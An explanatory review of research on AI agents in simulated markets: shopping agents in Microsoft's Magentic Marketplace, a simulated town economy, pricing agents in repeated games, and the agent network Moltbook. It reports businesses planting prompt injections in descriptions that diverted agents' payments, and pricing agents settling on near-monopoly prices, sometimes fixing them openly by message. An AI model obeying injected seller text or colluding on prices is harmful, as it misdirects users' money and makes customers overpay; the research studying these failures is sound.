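Agents in a larger market have to find each other, choose among hundreds of sellers and deal with businesses that lie, which two agents haggling over a folding bicycle don't have to do. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the agents bargain well. Researchers have run small trials with real goods, but they otherwise study such markets in simulation, where mistakes and attacks don't cost anyone money.

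### How Microsoft's marketplace works

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market, built mostly by Microsoft researchers, in which a language model acts for every customer and every business. In the larger version, 100 customers order from 300 Mexican restaurants. A second set of data replaces the restaurants with home-improvement contractors. The researchers generated all the businesses, prices and requests artificially. A purchase goes as follows:

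1. Every agent registers with a central server. A business's agent also supplies a short public description.
2. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches the market, and the server returns names and descriptions, ten to a page.
3. The agent messages the businesses it thinks promising. It has to ask about prices and facilities, because it doesn't know them in advance.
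4. A business's agent answers in ordinary text or sends a formal proposal that lists dishes, quantities and prices.
5. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by sending a payment for it.

The rules don't require an agent to collect several proposals before it pays.

### What counts as a good result

A customer in this market is satisfied only if the order includes every dish requested and the restaurant has every facility requested. Bansal and colleagues calculate each customer's gain, or utility, as

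U = V × F − P

P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. V is what a suitable meal is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the dishes. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities. Here is an invented market of three customers:

| Customer | Average price of the dishes | Value (V) | Requirements met (F) | Price paid (P) | Utility (U) |
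|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $10 | $20 | 1 | $8 | $12 |
| Ben | $15 | $30 | 1 | $16 | $14 |
| Chloe | $12 | $24 | 0 | $11 | −$11 |

Consumer welfare is 12 + 14 − 11 = $15. Chloe's agent found a below-average price, but the restaurant lacked the parking she needed. A suitable restaurant at $13 would have given her a utility of $11 and raised the total to $37, so the unsuitable choice reduced consumer welfare by $22. Ben did well despite paying more than the average. In this example, checking for parking improves welfare more than haggling over the price.

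The measure excludes businesses' gains and losses. If Ana had paid $6 instead of $8, consumer welfare would have risen by $2, but the restaurant would have lost the same amount.

Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules that used different information. One rule was to choose at random among restaurants that served the right dishes. Another was to choose the cheapest of those restaurants without checking their facilities. The best possible result came from always choosing the cheapest restaurant that met every requirement.

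With ordinary search, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better than choosing at random or choosing the cheapest dish. When each agent instead received the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. Microsoft's blog post of the same title, *Magentic Marketplace*, gives a different list of near-optimal models, but GPT-4.1 is on both lists. One open model, Qwen3-14b, could barely take part. It sometimes stopped without paying and sometimes kept buying with no clear criteria.

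### More options, worse purchases

One argument for shopping agents is that they can consider far more options than a person would. To test this, the researchers varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Consumer welfare fell for all five models as the list grew. It fell only 4.3% with GPT-4o, and Microsoft reports a drop from about 1,850 to 1,700 with GPT-4.1. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from about 1,800 to 600, and the model often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. With GPT-5, it fell 44%, but the researchers ran that model with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this result suggests.

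Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Contacting more did not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent over a hundred messages per customer when it had 100 results, but its welfare still dropped by about a fifth. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses reduce welfare by both lengthening the text the model has to process and making the first proposals to arrive more likely to be poor.

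An operator could avoid much of this loss by showing agents a short list of good matches. But whoever compiled that list would influence what customers bought.

### Why the first offer wins

Poor early proposals did so much damage because the agents tended to accept whichever proposal reached them first. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o did so 100% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

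Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. The ratio compares how often agents accepted the first proposal with how often they accepted the third, so it doesn't measure how much cheaper or better a late proposal would have to be to win. Its size is also uncertain. The published percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. With so few, a single purchase going the other way could cut a ratio of 14 to about 6. The direction of the bias is much clearer, because every model that could complete purchases reliably showed it.

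The order of search results mattered far less. When three identical businesses appeared in one list, the stronger models chose each about equally often. They could evidently treat options evenly when they saw them together, but they didn't wait for options that arrived one at a time. The agent loop may explain this, because the model works only from the messages it has received so far. If one of them is an acceptable proposal, the model can achieve its goal by paying for it, and it can't consider a better offer that will arrive ten seconds later.

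This bias would make businesses compete more on speed than on price. Suppose a restaurant can afford either to cut its prices by 10% or to make its agent reply faster. The price cut wins orders when customers' agents compare proposals. But if they pay for the first acceptable one, the cut helps only when the restaurant's proposal also arrives first, and a fast restaurant can charge more without losing customers. Accuracy would suffer too, because an agent that checks with the kitchen before replying will lose to one that promises the dish immediately. Once every restaurant had bought a faster system, none would have an advantage, and customers would gain only a fraction of a second.

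A marketplace could counter the bias by holding proposals for a minute and delivering them together, but this would work only for models that can ignore the order of a list. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on choices between real New York hotels. Five small or weak models picked the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 weighed the hotels' features, but their preferences differed widely. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and the small model Phi-4 Mini at $393.

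### False claims and hidden instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. Three of the tactics came from ordinary marketing: invented awards and certificates, invented popularity and reviews, and false warnings about competitors. The other two were prompt injections, which disguised orders to the customer's agent as part of its own instructions. The stronger version added fake emergencies involving rival restaurants. The results depended heavily on the model:

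| Model | Marketing tactics | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Strong version diverted some payments |
| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments to the liar | All payments went to the liar |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Fake awards and popularity won payments | All payments went to the liar |
| Qwen3-4B | Fake awards and popularity won payments | All payments went to the liar |

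Microsoft's paper and blog post conflict on GPT-4.1. The paper groups it with the resistant models, but a chart caption in the blog post describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Developers can treat prompt injection as an attack, because an honest restaurant has no reason to give orders to a customer's agent. Marketing claims are harder to handle because a genuine award is useful evidence about a restaurant, and the agents had no tool for checking whether an award was real. Every award in the test was false, so a model that ignored all awards would have scored perfectly, but it would serve its customers worse in a market where most businesses are honest.

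Other experiments confirm that claims resembling evidence influence models most. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), researchers gave a fictional brand the same specifications as a well-known one and added persuasive copy to its description. Copy that cited clinical trials or user testimonials overcame the models' preference for the known brand 50% to 73% of the time, while sales pressure such as claims of scarcity did so only 10% to 13% of the time.

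Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the influence of such claims in money. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence of marketing to the first, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. When the prices were equal, the model chose the first product at least 95% of the time with each of six kinds of sentence, so the sentences seemed equally effective. But the price increases needed to cancel their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the most effective sentence, a seller could charge about $121 for a $100 pair of headphones before the model became as likely to choose the rival.

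### Whether newer models do better

The marketplace experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with later ones. Narrower tests suggest that newer models buy more carefully but don't reliably get better deals.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a 2026 follow-up, had buyers' agents negotiate with a seller's agent over a single product. It scored each buyer's share of the available gain and, separately, whether the buyer's agent negotiated competently, for example by gathering information and making counter-offers. The older GPT-4.1 did badly on both in 95% of tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash usually negotiated competently but still got poor deals in roughly 90% of tasks. On average, all four models captured almost none of the available gain. Explicitly instructing GPT-5.4 to fight for the user raised its result by only 0.12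 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This test can't show whether the newer models would wait for a second proposal, because it had only one seller, whose opening price was always above the buyer's limit. The poor results may also be specific to the set-up, since Gemini 3 Pro did well as a buyer in Liang and Xu's simulations.

More reasoning may not help much. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, it reached agreement in an average of 2.5 rounds instead of 3, but the two sides divided the gains as before. Training seems more promising. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute weak bargaining to the way developers train assistants to be open, agreeable and keen to reach consensus. These habits suit a conversation with the user but cost the user money when the agent faces a seller. The researchers trained a model with only 4 billion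 parameters on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling. As a buyer, it opened below its target price 3% of the time before training and 78% of the time afterwards. The trained model's average score across the six settings was 0.627, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.613.

Small recent models remain easy to influence with flattering descriptions. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini chose between pairs of software tools. Adding praise to a tool's description raised its share of choices by about 43 percentage points. When the descriptions were identical, the share for the tool listed first was about 72 points higher than for the other. Claims the models could check influenced them no more than praise did, and praise sometimes led them to choose tools that couldn't do the job. In a test of five models, a warning in the instructions helped only one. None of these experiments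 includes the strongest models on sale in December 2026, which may be harder to fool.

### A town where extra money stayed with the businesses

Most of the faults in Microsoft's market are mistakes by individual agents, such as paying too soon or believing a fake award. In a simulated town, the failure is in the economy as a whole, which barely responds to a large change even though agents carry out their everyday transactions.

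In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulated copy of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could change. The software recorded every transfer of money. The main runs lasted two simulated weeks, and all the agents in them ran on the model Qwen3.8-27B.

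To see how the town would respond to demand, the researchers compared runs with few tourists and runs with many:

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists arriving per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Businesses with any trade | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per trading business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Total business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Total wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
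| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Revenue rose because 50% more businesses had customers and each took in about three times as much. Wages hardly changed, and the 3% difference could easily be due to chance. They were 90% of revenue in the quiet town but only 20% in the busy one, so the owners kept nearly all the extra revenue.

Regmi and colleagues then tested giving money directly to households, with grants of 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen days later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money, and what they hadn't spent couldn't raise anyone else's income. The researchers estimate that the agents spent 3% to 4% of the grant, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. Timing may explain part of that gap, because people may spread their spending over months.

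With so little money moving, the agents' wealth rankings barely changed in two weeks. The correlation between agents' starting and final ranks was 0.964, where 1 would mean that the order did not change. It fell to 0.832 in four 12-week runs and to 0.752 in a single 26-week run. The share of agents who moved into a different fifth of the wealth distribution rose from 21% at two weeks to 45% at 12 weeks and 46% at 26. Most studies of agent societies stop after a week or two, so a slowly changing society could easily look fixed.

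The longer runs used the ordinary number of tourists throughout, so they don't show whether wages or prices eventually catch up with demand, or whether a tourist boom would benefit workers after six months.

### How competent agents fail to adjust together

About 96% of the agents' attempts at economic actions succeeded, so the town's wages did not stay flat because its agents were failing at their tasks. For a tourist boom to reach workers, somebody has to do something that isn't part of any sale:

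1. Tourists spend more at a café.
2. The owner's agent recognises that demand has changed and raises prices, or raises wages to attract more staff.
3. Workers with higher wages spend more at other businesses.
4. The owners of those businesses face the same decision.

The town did not get past the first step. Agents used the price-changing tool only about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 tool calls. A café whose owner never uses it still serves every customer and earns three times as much, so the owner's agent has no sign that it has missed anything. Testing that café alone would not reveal a fault either. The failure appears only in the town's total wages, which no agent is assigned to monitor.

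In a human town, waiters would threaten to move to the café next door, and the owner would have to respond. Owners in the simulation faced little such pressure. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that a system without incentives to change wages or prices will concentrate gains in firms "by construction", and they did not test whether a simple reminder to owners would help. Real restaurants also rarely change their menu prices within two weeks. The experiment therefore shows that competence at individual tasks isn't enough to make an economy adjust, but it doesn't show that language models are unable to adjust one.

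Missing incentives don't explain all of the agents' behavior. The software limited how many conversations an agent could join, which caused 97% of invitations to fail. The agents received a readable error message thousands of times but kept sending invitations at the same rate. Agents running a second model, gpt-oss-20b, behaved much the same way, although every measured economic result was different. For example, median wealth was 23% lower.

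Agents can also fail to adjust even when they have a clear incentive to. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, had newer models trade in a double auction, the system that most stock exchanges use. Buyers and sellers post public offers, and a trade happens when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. Each of the 11 buyers knew only the most it could pay, and each of the 11 sellers knew only the least it could accept. Traders would gain the most in total from six trades at around $2. In a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, human traders came close to this result without anyone telling them the price. Over five rounds, the typical gap between the human traders' prices and $2 shrank from 11.8% to 3.5%.

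None of the language models did as well. GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily, from 27.6% to 11.7%, and by the last round its market achieved 91% of the possible gains. The larger GPT-5.4 did much worse. Its traders completed only two to four of the six trades per round on average and achieved 36% to 67% of the possible gains. They kept improving their offers by one cent at a time while waiting for the other side to give way. At that pace, closing a gap of $1 takes 100 turns, and each round had only 300 turns for all 22 traders.

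Holding out is sensible for one trader if the others will concede, but when they all do it, many of them go home without a trade. Customers' agents in Microsoft's market had the opposite fault, because they settled too quickly. Training agents to bargain harder, as Hua and colleagues did, could therefore help each user and still make the market worse if everyone did it. (Struski and colleagues add that prices which fail to settle at the competitive level are not by themselves proof of collusion.)

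### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that a failure is possible, and researchers can find its cause by changing one feature at a time. But it can't show how common the failure would be in a real market, because the researchers choose the customers, the rules and the pressures on sellers, and different choices can produce a very different economy. *SimCity* (2025) used language models as households, firms, a government and a central bank, and its simulated city reproduced a list of well-known economic patterns. However, it did not calibrate the simulation with real-world data, and it cautions that the simulation is not a prediction of reality.

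Small details of the software can also produce an effect that looks economic. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) re-examined their own simulation of hotel bookings, in which two rules protecting buyers had appeared to increase the total gains from trade by 87, 35 and 29 units for three sizes of model. But agents under the rules had also used a different format for offers and a different method of choosing. Once every agent used the same format and method, the effects became +7, −14 and +24. When Zhu and Chang repeated the four cases with the largest gains, their average gain fell from 229 to 38, which was within the range of chance.

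They propose four checks before anyone draws a policy conclusion from such a market. First, sellers must respond to their incentives. Second, only the policy under study may differ between the groups. Third, the effect must be larger than the random variation between runs. Fourth, the results must count gains and losses on both sides. The town's cash grant does well on the second check, because the researchers chose recipients at random and had them live in the same run as non-recipients. The town's wage result is weaker on the first, because owners had little reason to raise pay. Microsoft's measure of consumer welfare falls short on the fourth, because it leaves out what businesses gain or lose.

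Businesses in Microsoft's market also never learned from earlier sales, whereas real sellers would change their prices once agents became common. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated that response in a car rental market where half the customers had an assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra. When sellers' behaviour was fixed, the assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day. When sellers could respond, they raised their daily rates, and the saving fell to $8.70. A market with fixed sellers may therefore overstate customers' long-run gains.

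Economic theory suggests that customers without assistants would pay for some of those savings through higher rates. A simpler model, in which sellers followed fixed rules, predicted that they would pay $3.60 more a day. In the market run by language models, the increase was about $0.40, too small to distinguish from zero, partly because sellers also cut the hidden fees these customers had been paying. Neither figure is a reliable forecast for real renters. Simulated renters read the terms and conditions on 82.5% of days, while studies that tracked real shoppers found that at most 1% open a licence agreement.

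## Pricing agents that settle on high prices

Sellers' agents respond to each other as well as to customers, and this alone can raise prices. When managers meet and fix a price, they form a cartel, which most countries prohibit. Software can produce a similar result without communicating, just by reacting to the other seller's prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) examines whether language models do this. It uses "collusion" broadly, to mean prices above the competitive level that learning software reaches without being designed to.

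### The repeated pricing game

The pricing game comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues. They tested Q-learning, an older technique in which a program learns by long trial and error which price earns the most in each situation. Language models don't need this training period, so a shop could use one immediately.

Two firms sell similar but not identical products, so the cheaper firm attracts many, but not all, of the other's customers. Each unit costs $1 to make. In each of 300 periods, both firms set their prices at the same time, and a formula determines how much each sells. If both prices are high, some customers buy nothing.

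Fish and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 set each firm's price. Before each decision, the model received:

- an instruction to maximise the firm's profit in the long run
- the cost of a unit and a price above which nobody would buy
- up to 100 periods of history, with both firms' prices but only its own sales and profits
- the plans and insights it had written down in the previous period

The model did not receive the demand formula or any hint that its competitor was also software. It could not send messages, and its instructions did not mention retaliation or keeping prices up.

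The results can be compared with two benchmarks, a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.92. If both firms charge the competitive price, neither can earn more in that period by changing its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge to maximize their combined profit.

### What one price cut earns and costs

The game's demand formula gives each firm a profit of about $22.30 per period when both charge the competitive price and $33.75 when both charge the monopoly price. If both are charging $1.92, firm A can maximize its profit for a single period by cutting its price to $1.66. Its sales would rise from 37 units to 62 and its profit to $41, while firm B's profit would fall to about $20.

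What happens to A afterwards depends on B:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | A's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 | $33.75 | $101 |
| A cuts to $1.66 and B never responds | $41.00 | $41.00 | $41.00 | $123 |
| A cuts, both charge $1.47 for one period, then both return to $1.92 | $41.00 | $22.30 | $33.75 | $97 |
| A cuts, and both charge $1.47 from then on | $41.00 | $22.30 | $22.30 | $86 |

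The cut gains A about $7.20 in the first period, but a single period of price war costs it about $11.50. Undercutting therefore pays if B reacts slowly or not at all, or if A values the next period's profit at less than about 63% of this period's. Otherwise A does better by holding the high price. The same is true of B, so both can keep prices high without promising each other anything.

### How far prices rose

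Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. The profit-focused version repeated that long-run profit was the goal and told the agent not to "undermine profitability". The sales-focused version encouraged risky experiments and said that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales.

With the sales-focused instructions, prices in the last 50 periods averaged $1.69, about 15% above the competitive level. With the profit-focused instructions, prices were substantially higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and the firms' combined profits came close to the monopoly maximum. The extra information about sales does not explain the gap, because agents with the profit-focused instructions answered yes all 20 times the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more. The difference in emphasis was enough to raise prices, and a shopkeeper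 could write either version without suspecting that it affected competition.

In a third version, the researchers told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. Prices again averaged $1.69. This is consistent with the example above, in which only a very impatient seller gains by cutting its price.

### Whether fear of a price war keeps prices up

The agents' written plans sometimes warned against starting a price war, but a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its output. So Fish and colleagues restarted their runs from an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model choose its price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount.

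The plans therefore affect prices, and concern about price wars is one cause of high prices. It is probably not the only cause, since 4 cents is less than a tenth of the difference between the two benchmarks. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

A rival might not retaliate enough to make a price cut unprofitable. In the runs with profit-focused instructions, when one firm's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was only about 1 cent lower in the next period. At that rate, the rival would respond to A's 26-cent cut by lowering its own price by less than 3 cents, and A would still gain substantially. This estimate comes from ordinary price fluctuations, so it may not indicate how an agent would react to a large, deliberate cut.

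*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that high prices alone cannot show whether pricing agents have formed a cartel. A cartel exists only if the other sellers respond to a price cut strongly enough to make it unprofitable. Prices may also be high because the agents have misread their market, which would need a different remedy.

Some agents clearly misread the situation. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a version of the same game, using the cheapest models from four companies. Once prices had settled, Gemini agents cut their prices only 22% of the time after being newly undercut, and Claude agents only 18%. In 4 of the 20 markets where every seller used Gemini, all the agents stayed at their opening price of $3, which was so far above the monopoly price that each firm earned less than half of what it would have made under competition. In their notes,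 the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Customers overpay whether pricing agents are only misreading the market or are keeping prices high by retaliating against price cuts. If they are only misreading the market, a seller with a better agent could profit by undercutting the others, and prices might fall without help from regulators. If they are retaliating, more capable agents may keep prices high more reliably.

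### Newer models and less similar sellers

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused runs with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. Like GPT-4, it charged high prices, averaging $1.79, or 22% above the competitive level.

Most of these tests gave both sellers the same model, instructions and information, which real competitors rarely have. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these conditions one at a time. They ran their main experiments on a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and repeated some with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. A "patient" agent had instructions to value future profits almost as highly as current ones, and a "short-sighted" agent to consider only the current period. The table shows how far prices ended up from the competitive level:

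| Two sellers' agents | DeepSeek-R1 (small) | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |
| Both patient, told to avoid collusion | not tested | −29% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile. Their DeepSeek results support this, but GPT-5 mini kept prices more than a third above the competitive level even when the sellers differed. Each GPT-5 mini figure comes from only five runs.

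A plain instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices down nearly to cost, but it may not work everywhere. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and found that a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. A seller also has little reason to add an instruction that lowers its profits, and a regulator would find it hard to check for one.

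Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program was more disruptive. The two never settled on a common price in 1,000 periods, and prices ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. The language model kept trying to establish a steady high price, but the Q-learning program jumped between prices and did not respond.

### Whether more sellers or more models help

Economists generally expect collusion to get harder as sellers are added, because each seller has more to gain from cutting its price. Keppo and colleagues found that three patient agents charged $2.00, which was 36% above the competitive level, and four charged $1.63, which was 11% above it. Five agents failed to settle on a price, and their lowest price averaged $1.51 at the end, 3% above the competitive level.

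Those percentages understate the problem because they use the competitive price for two sellers, and competition among more sellers should push prices lower. Lee puts the competitive price for four sellers at $1.33, using the same demand formula and settings that give $1.47 for two. The four agents charged $1.63, about 23% more. The formula gives $1.31 for five sellers, so even the lowest of their prices was about 15% too high. Adding sellers weakened collusion in this experiment but did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

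Lee's results also show that four sellers can be too few to keep prices competitive. When all four agents ran on Claude, the firms captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. The figure was 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Markets run by GPT-5 nano had the highest prices, but a regulator who looked only at profits would have thought they were competitive. These firms earned less than they would have under competition because their prices drifted to an average of $2.62, well above the monopoly price of $2.05, and drove customers away.

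Mixing models had no consistent effect. Two Claude and two Gemini agents captured 92% of the extra profit, more than either model did alone. With one agent from each of the four companies, the firms captured only 2%, and prices averaged $1.41. Lee treats the drop in the four-company mix as significant, but none of the effects of mixing is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The differences between models are much more certain. A market with several AI suppliers may therefore be no cheaper for customers, depending on the suppliers.

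### How an agent's information changes its prices

The same model can also price competitively in one set-up and not in another. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, began with agents like those of Fish and colleagues, which charged roughly the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price reduced the excess over the competitive price by about half, and so did replacing the period-by-period history with a summary. When the researchers made both changes and had the model choose a spread of prices only once every 50 periods, the excess fell to 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

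A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions would probably miss much of what determines the prices it sets. Hiding rivals' prices from agents does not reliably prevent high prices. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because the rival kept returning to a high price. The agent charged slightly less than the rival and took 71% of the profit, while customers still paid well above the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues ran most of their mixed markets only once, so these cases show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

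### When agents can send messages

All of these agents influenced each other only through prices. When sellers' agents can also talk, they often fix prices openly. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents used messages to propose a price of 15 in the first turn, agreed to it and kept reminding each other of the benefits. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to set minimum prices, though their only instruction was to maximise profit.

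*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, and less under regulatory oversight. However, messages leave a record that investigators can read, unlike silent price-matching.

### Why competition law has difficulty with this

Competition law mainly covers agreements, so it generally allows a shop to look at the prices across the road and decide not to start a price war, even if prices stay high at both shops as a result. Economists call this tacit collusion. Proving a cartel normally requires evidence of an agreement, such as a meeting or an email.

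The agents in the original experiment made no agreement, and their owners would not have needed to intend one. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. Several merchants could each ask beforehand, get that answer, delegate their pricing in good faith and end up charging nearly monopoly prices.

Daniel Glad, the US Justice Department's acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, warned companies in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that they must understand their pricing technology and that "'The model did it' is not compliance." According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), he said competitors may not knowingly use an algorithm to do what they could not lawfully do by agreement. But prosecutors would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the competitors agreed, according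 to Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*.

According to Epstein Becker Green's *Remarks Provide DOJ Viewpoint on Algorithmic Collusion and Possible Criminal Liability*, one sign of such an agreement would be an understanding among competitors that the software will use their confidential data to set each other's prices. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, rests on a similar concern. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that a November 2025 settlement bars RealPage from using real-time, detailed pricing data. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had proposed a settlement with another large landlord, and a court had allowed several states to pursue their own claims.

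The RealPage case was civil. No court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*; a 2015 prosecution ended in a plea deal. The department plans to look next at language models that serve as a hub through which several competitors coordinate prices, according to the summary of the speech in MLex's *US DOJ enforcer says Antitrust Division thinking on AI pricing conspiracies* (2026).

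None of this clearly covers two shops whose separate agents read each other's public prices, because the shops share no confidential data and have no understanding with each other. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal information as support for restricting data-sharing, but the information they hid from one agent was its competitor's past prices, which any online shop displays. A ban on sharing confidential data would leave those prices visible.

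Changing the law to target conduct instead of agreements would also raise the question of whom to blame. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to open with and settle on the highest prices, but they earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced a few cents below them. A rule that penalised whoever raised the price would miss the sellers who gained most from the increase.

### Whether high prices would survive in a real market

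There appears to be no published study of whether language-model agents have raised real prices. Keppo and colleagues say such systems are too new to have produced enough public data. But companies have started to use them. Fish and colleagues list Delta and Virgin Atlantic, which have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

The nearest evidence comes from simpler pricing software at German petrol stations, where margins rose if both competing stations had adopted it but not if only one had. This fits the game, in which a high price is profitable only if the other seller also charges one. The evidence doesn't establish how a language model would set prices in the same market.

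Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many complications. In real markets, new sellers can enter, costs change, and a shop can offer discounts that its competitors never see. A seller can also choose software that takes advantage of a rival's high price. Bichler and colleagues matched a language-model agent against a learning algorithm that could see the agent's prices and stayed one or two price steps below them. The algorithm took 71% of the profit over 300 periods, and the language model gave up its high price after about 200. Any seller who expected this would have a good reason to buy such an algorithm, which is perhaps the best argument that competition could correct the problem by itself.

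That argument is weaker where few sellers compete and all of them can react within minutes, because a seller that undercuts the others has little time to profit. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when researchers made demand vary at random or gave one firm a better product. The most exposed markets are therefore probably those with two or three established sellers, public prices and similar pricing agents. Regulators could look there first, but they would need records of individual price changes, since an average price cannot show whether sellers are retaliating against price cuts or have simply not tried cutting prices.

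## Moltbook, a social network for agents

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, and other agents comment on the posts or vote them up or down. People may read the site, but only agents are supposed to post. Unlike pricing agents, which influence one another through prices, agents on Moltbook influence one another through text, which can include advertisements and instructions as well as opinions.

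Within days, posts about machine consciousness, the end of humanity and a lobster-themed religion named Crustafarianism had made news around the world. Ning Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Researchers have since collected millions of posts and can describe in detail what appeared on the site, but they have more difficulty establishing how much of it people were responsible for.

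### How people set up the agents

The agents run on OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to the apps and files on its owner's computer. The owner describes the agent's personality in a file named SOUL.md. A second file, SKILL.md, contains Moltbook's guidance, including suggestions for posts such as "share something you helped your human with today". OpenClaw runs the agent on a schedule called a heartbeat, usually every four hours or more. Each time, the agent reads the site, posts or comments if its instructions call for it, and then stays inactive until the next run.

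Moltbook soon reported 1.5 million registered agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each. Most of the agents were inactive, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 that had posted or commented by early October.

Up to 124,000 agents were active on Moltbook in a week when it launched, but that number has since fallen more than tenfold. In early October the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents became active daily. Meta, the company behind the shopping agent Muse, bought Moltbook on 10 March. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) found no visible change in activity around that date. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent must now solve a disguised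 maths problem before its post becomes visible. This makes it harder for a person to post by hand, but it doesn't show who decided what the post should say.

### Why the numbers look human

To compare Moltbook with human platforms, De Marzo and colleagues collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 27 January to 6 October 2026. They first removed 33,578 posts that spam programs had flooded with comments. These were 0.8% of posts but held about half of the stored comments.

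In the remaining data, attention was heavy-tailed, with most posts drawing few comments and a small number drawing thousands. Submolt sizes followed a similar pattern. New comments slowed as a post aged, much as they do on Twitter, and most posts stopped drawing comments within hours.

On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments typically has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. The study found that the gap was not explained by downvotes, the author's standing, contentious topics or the timing of votes.

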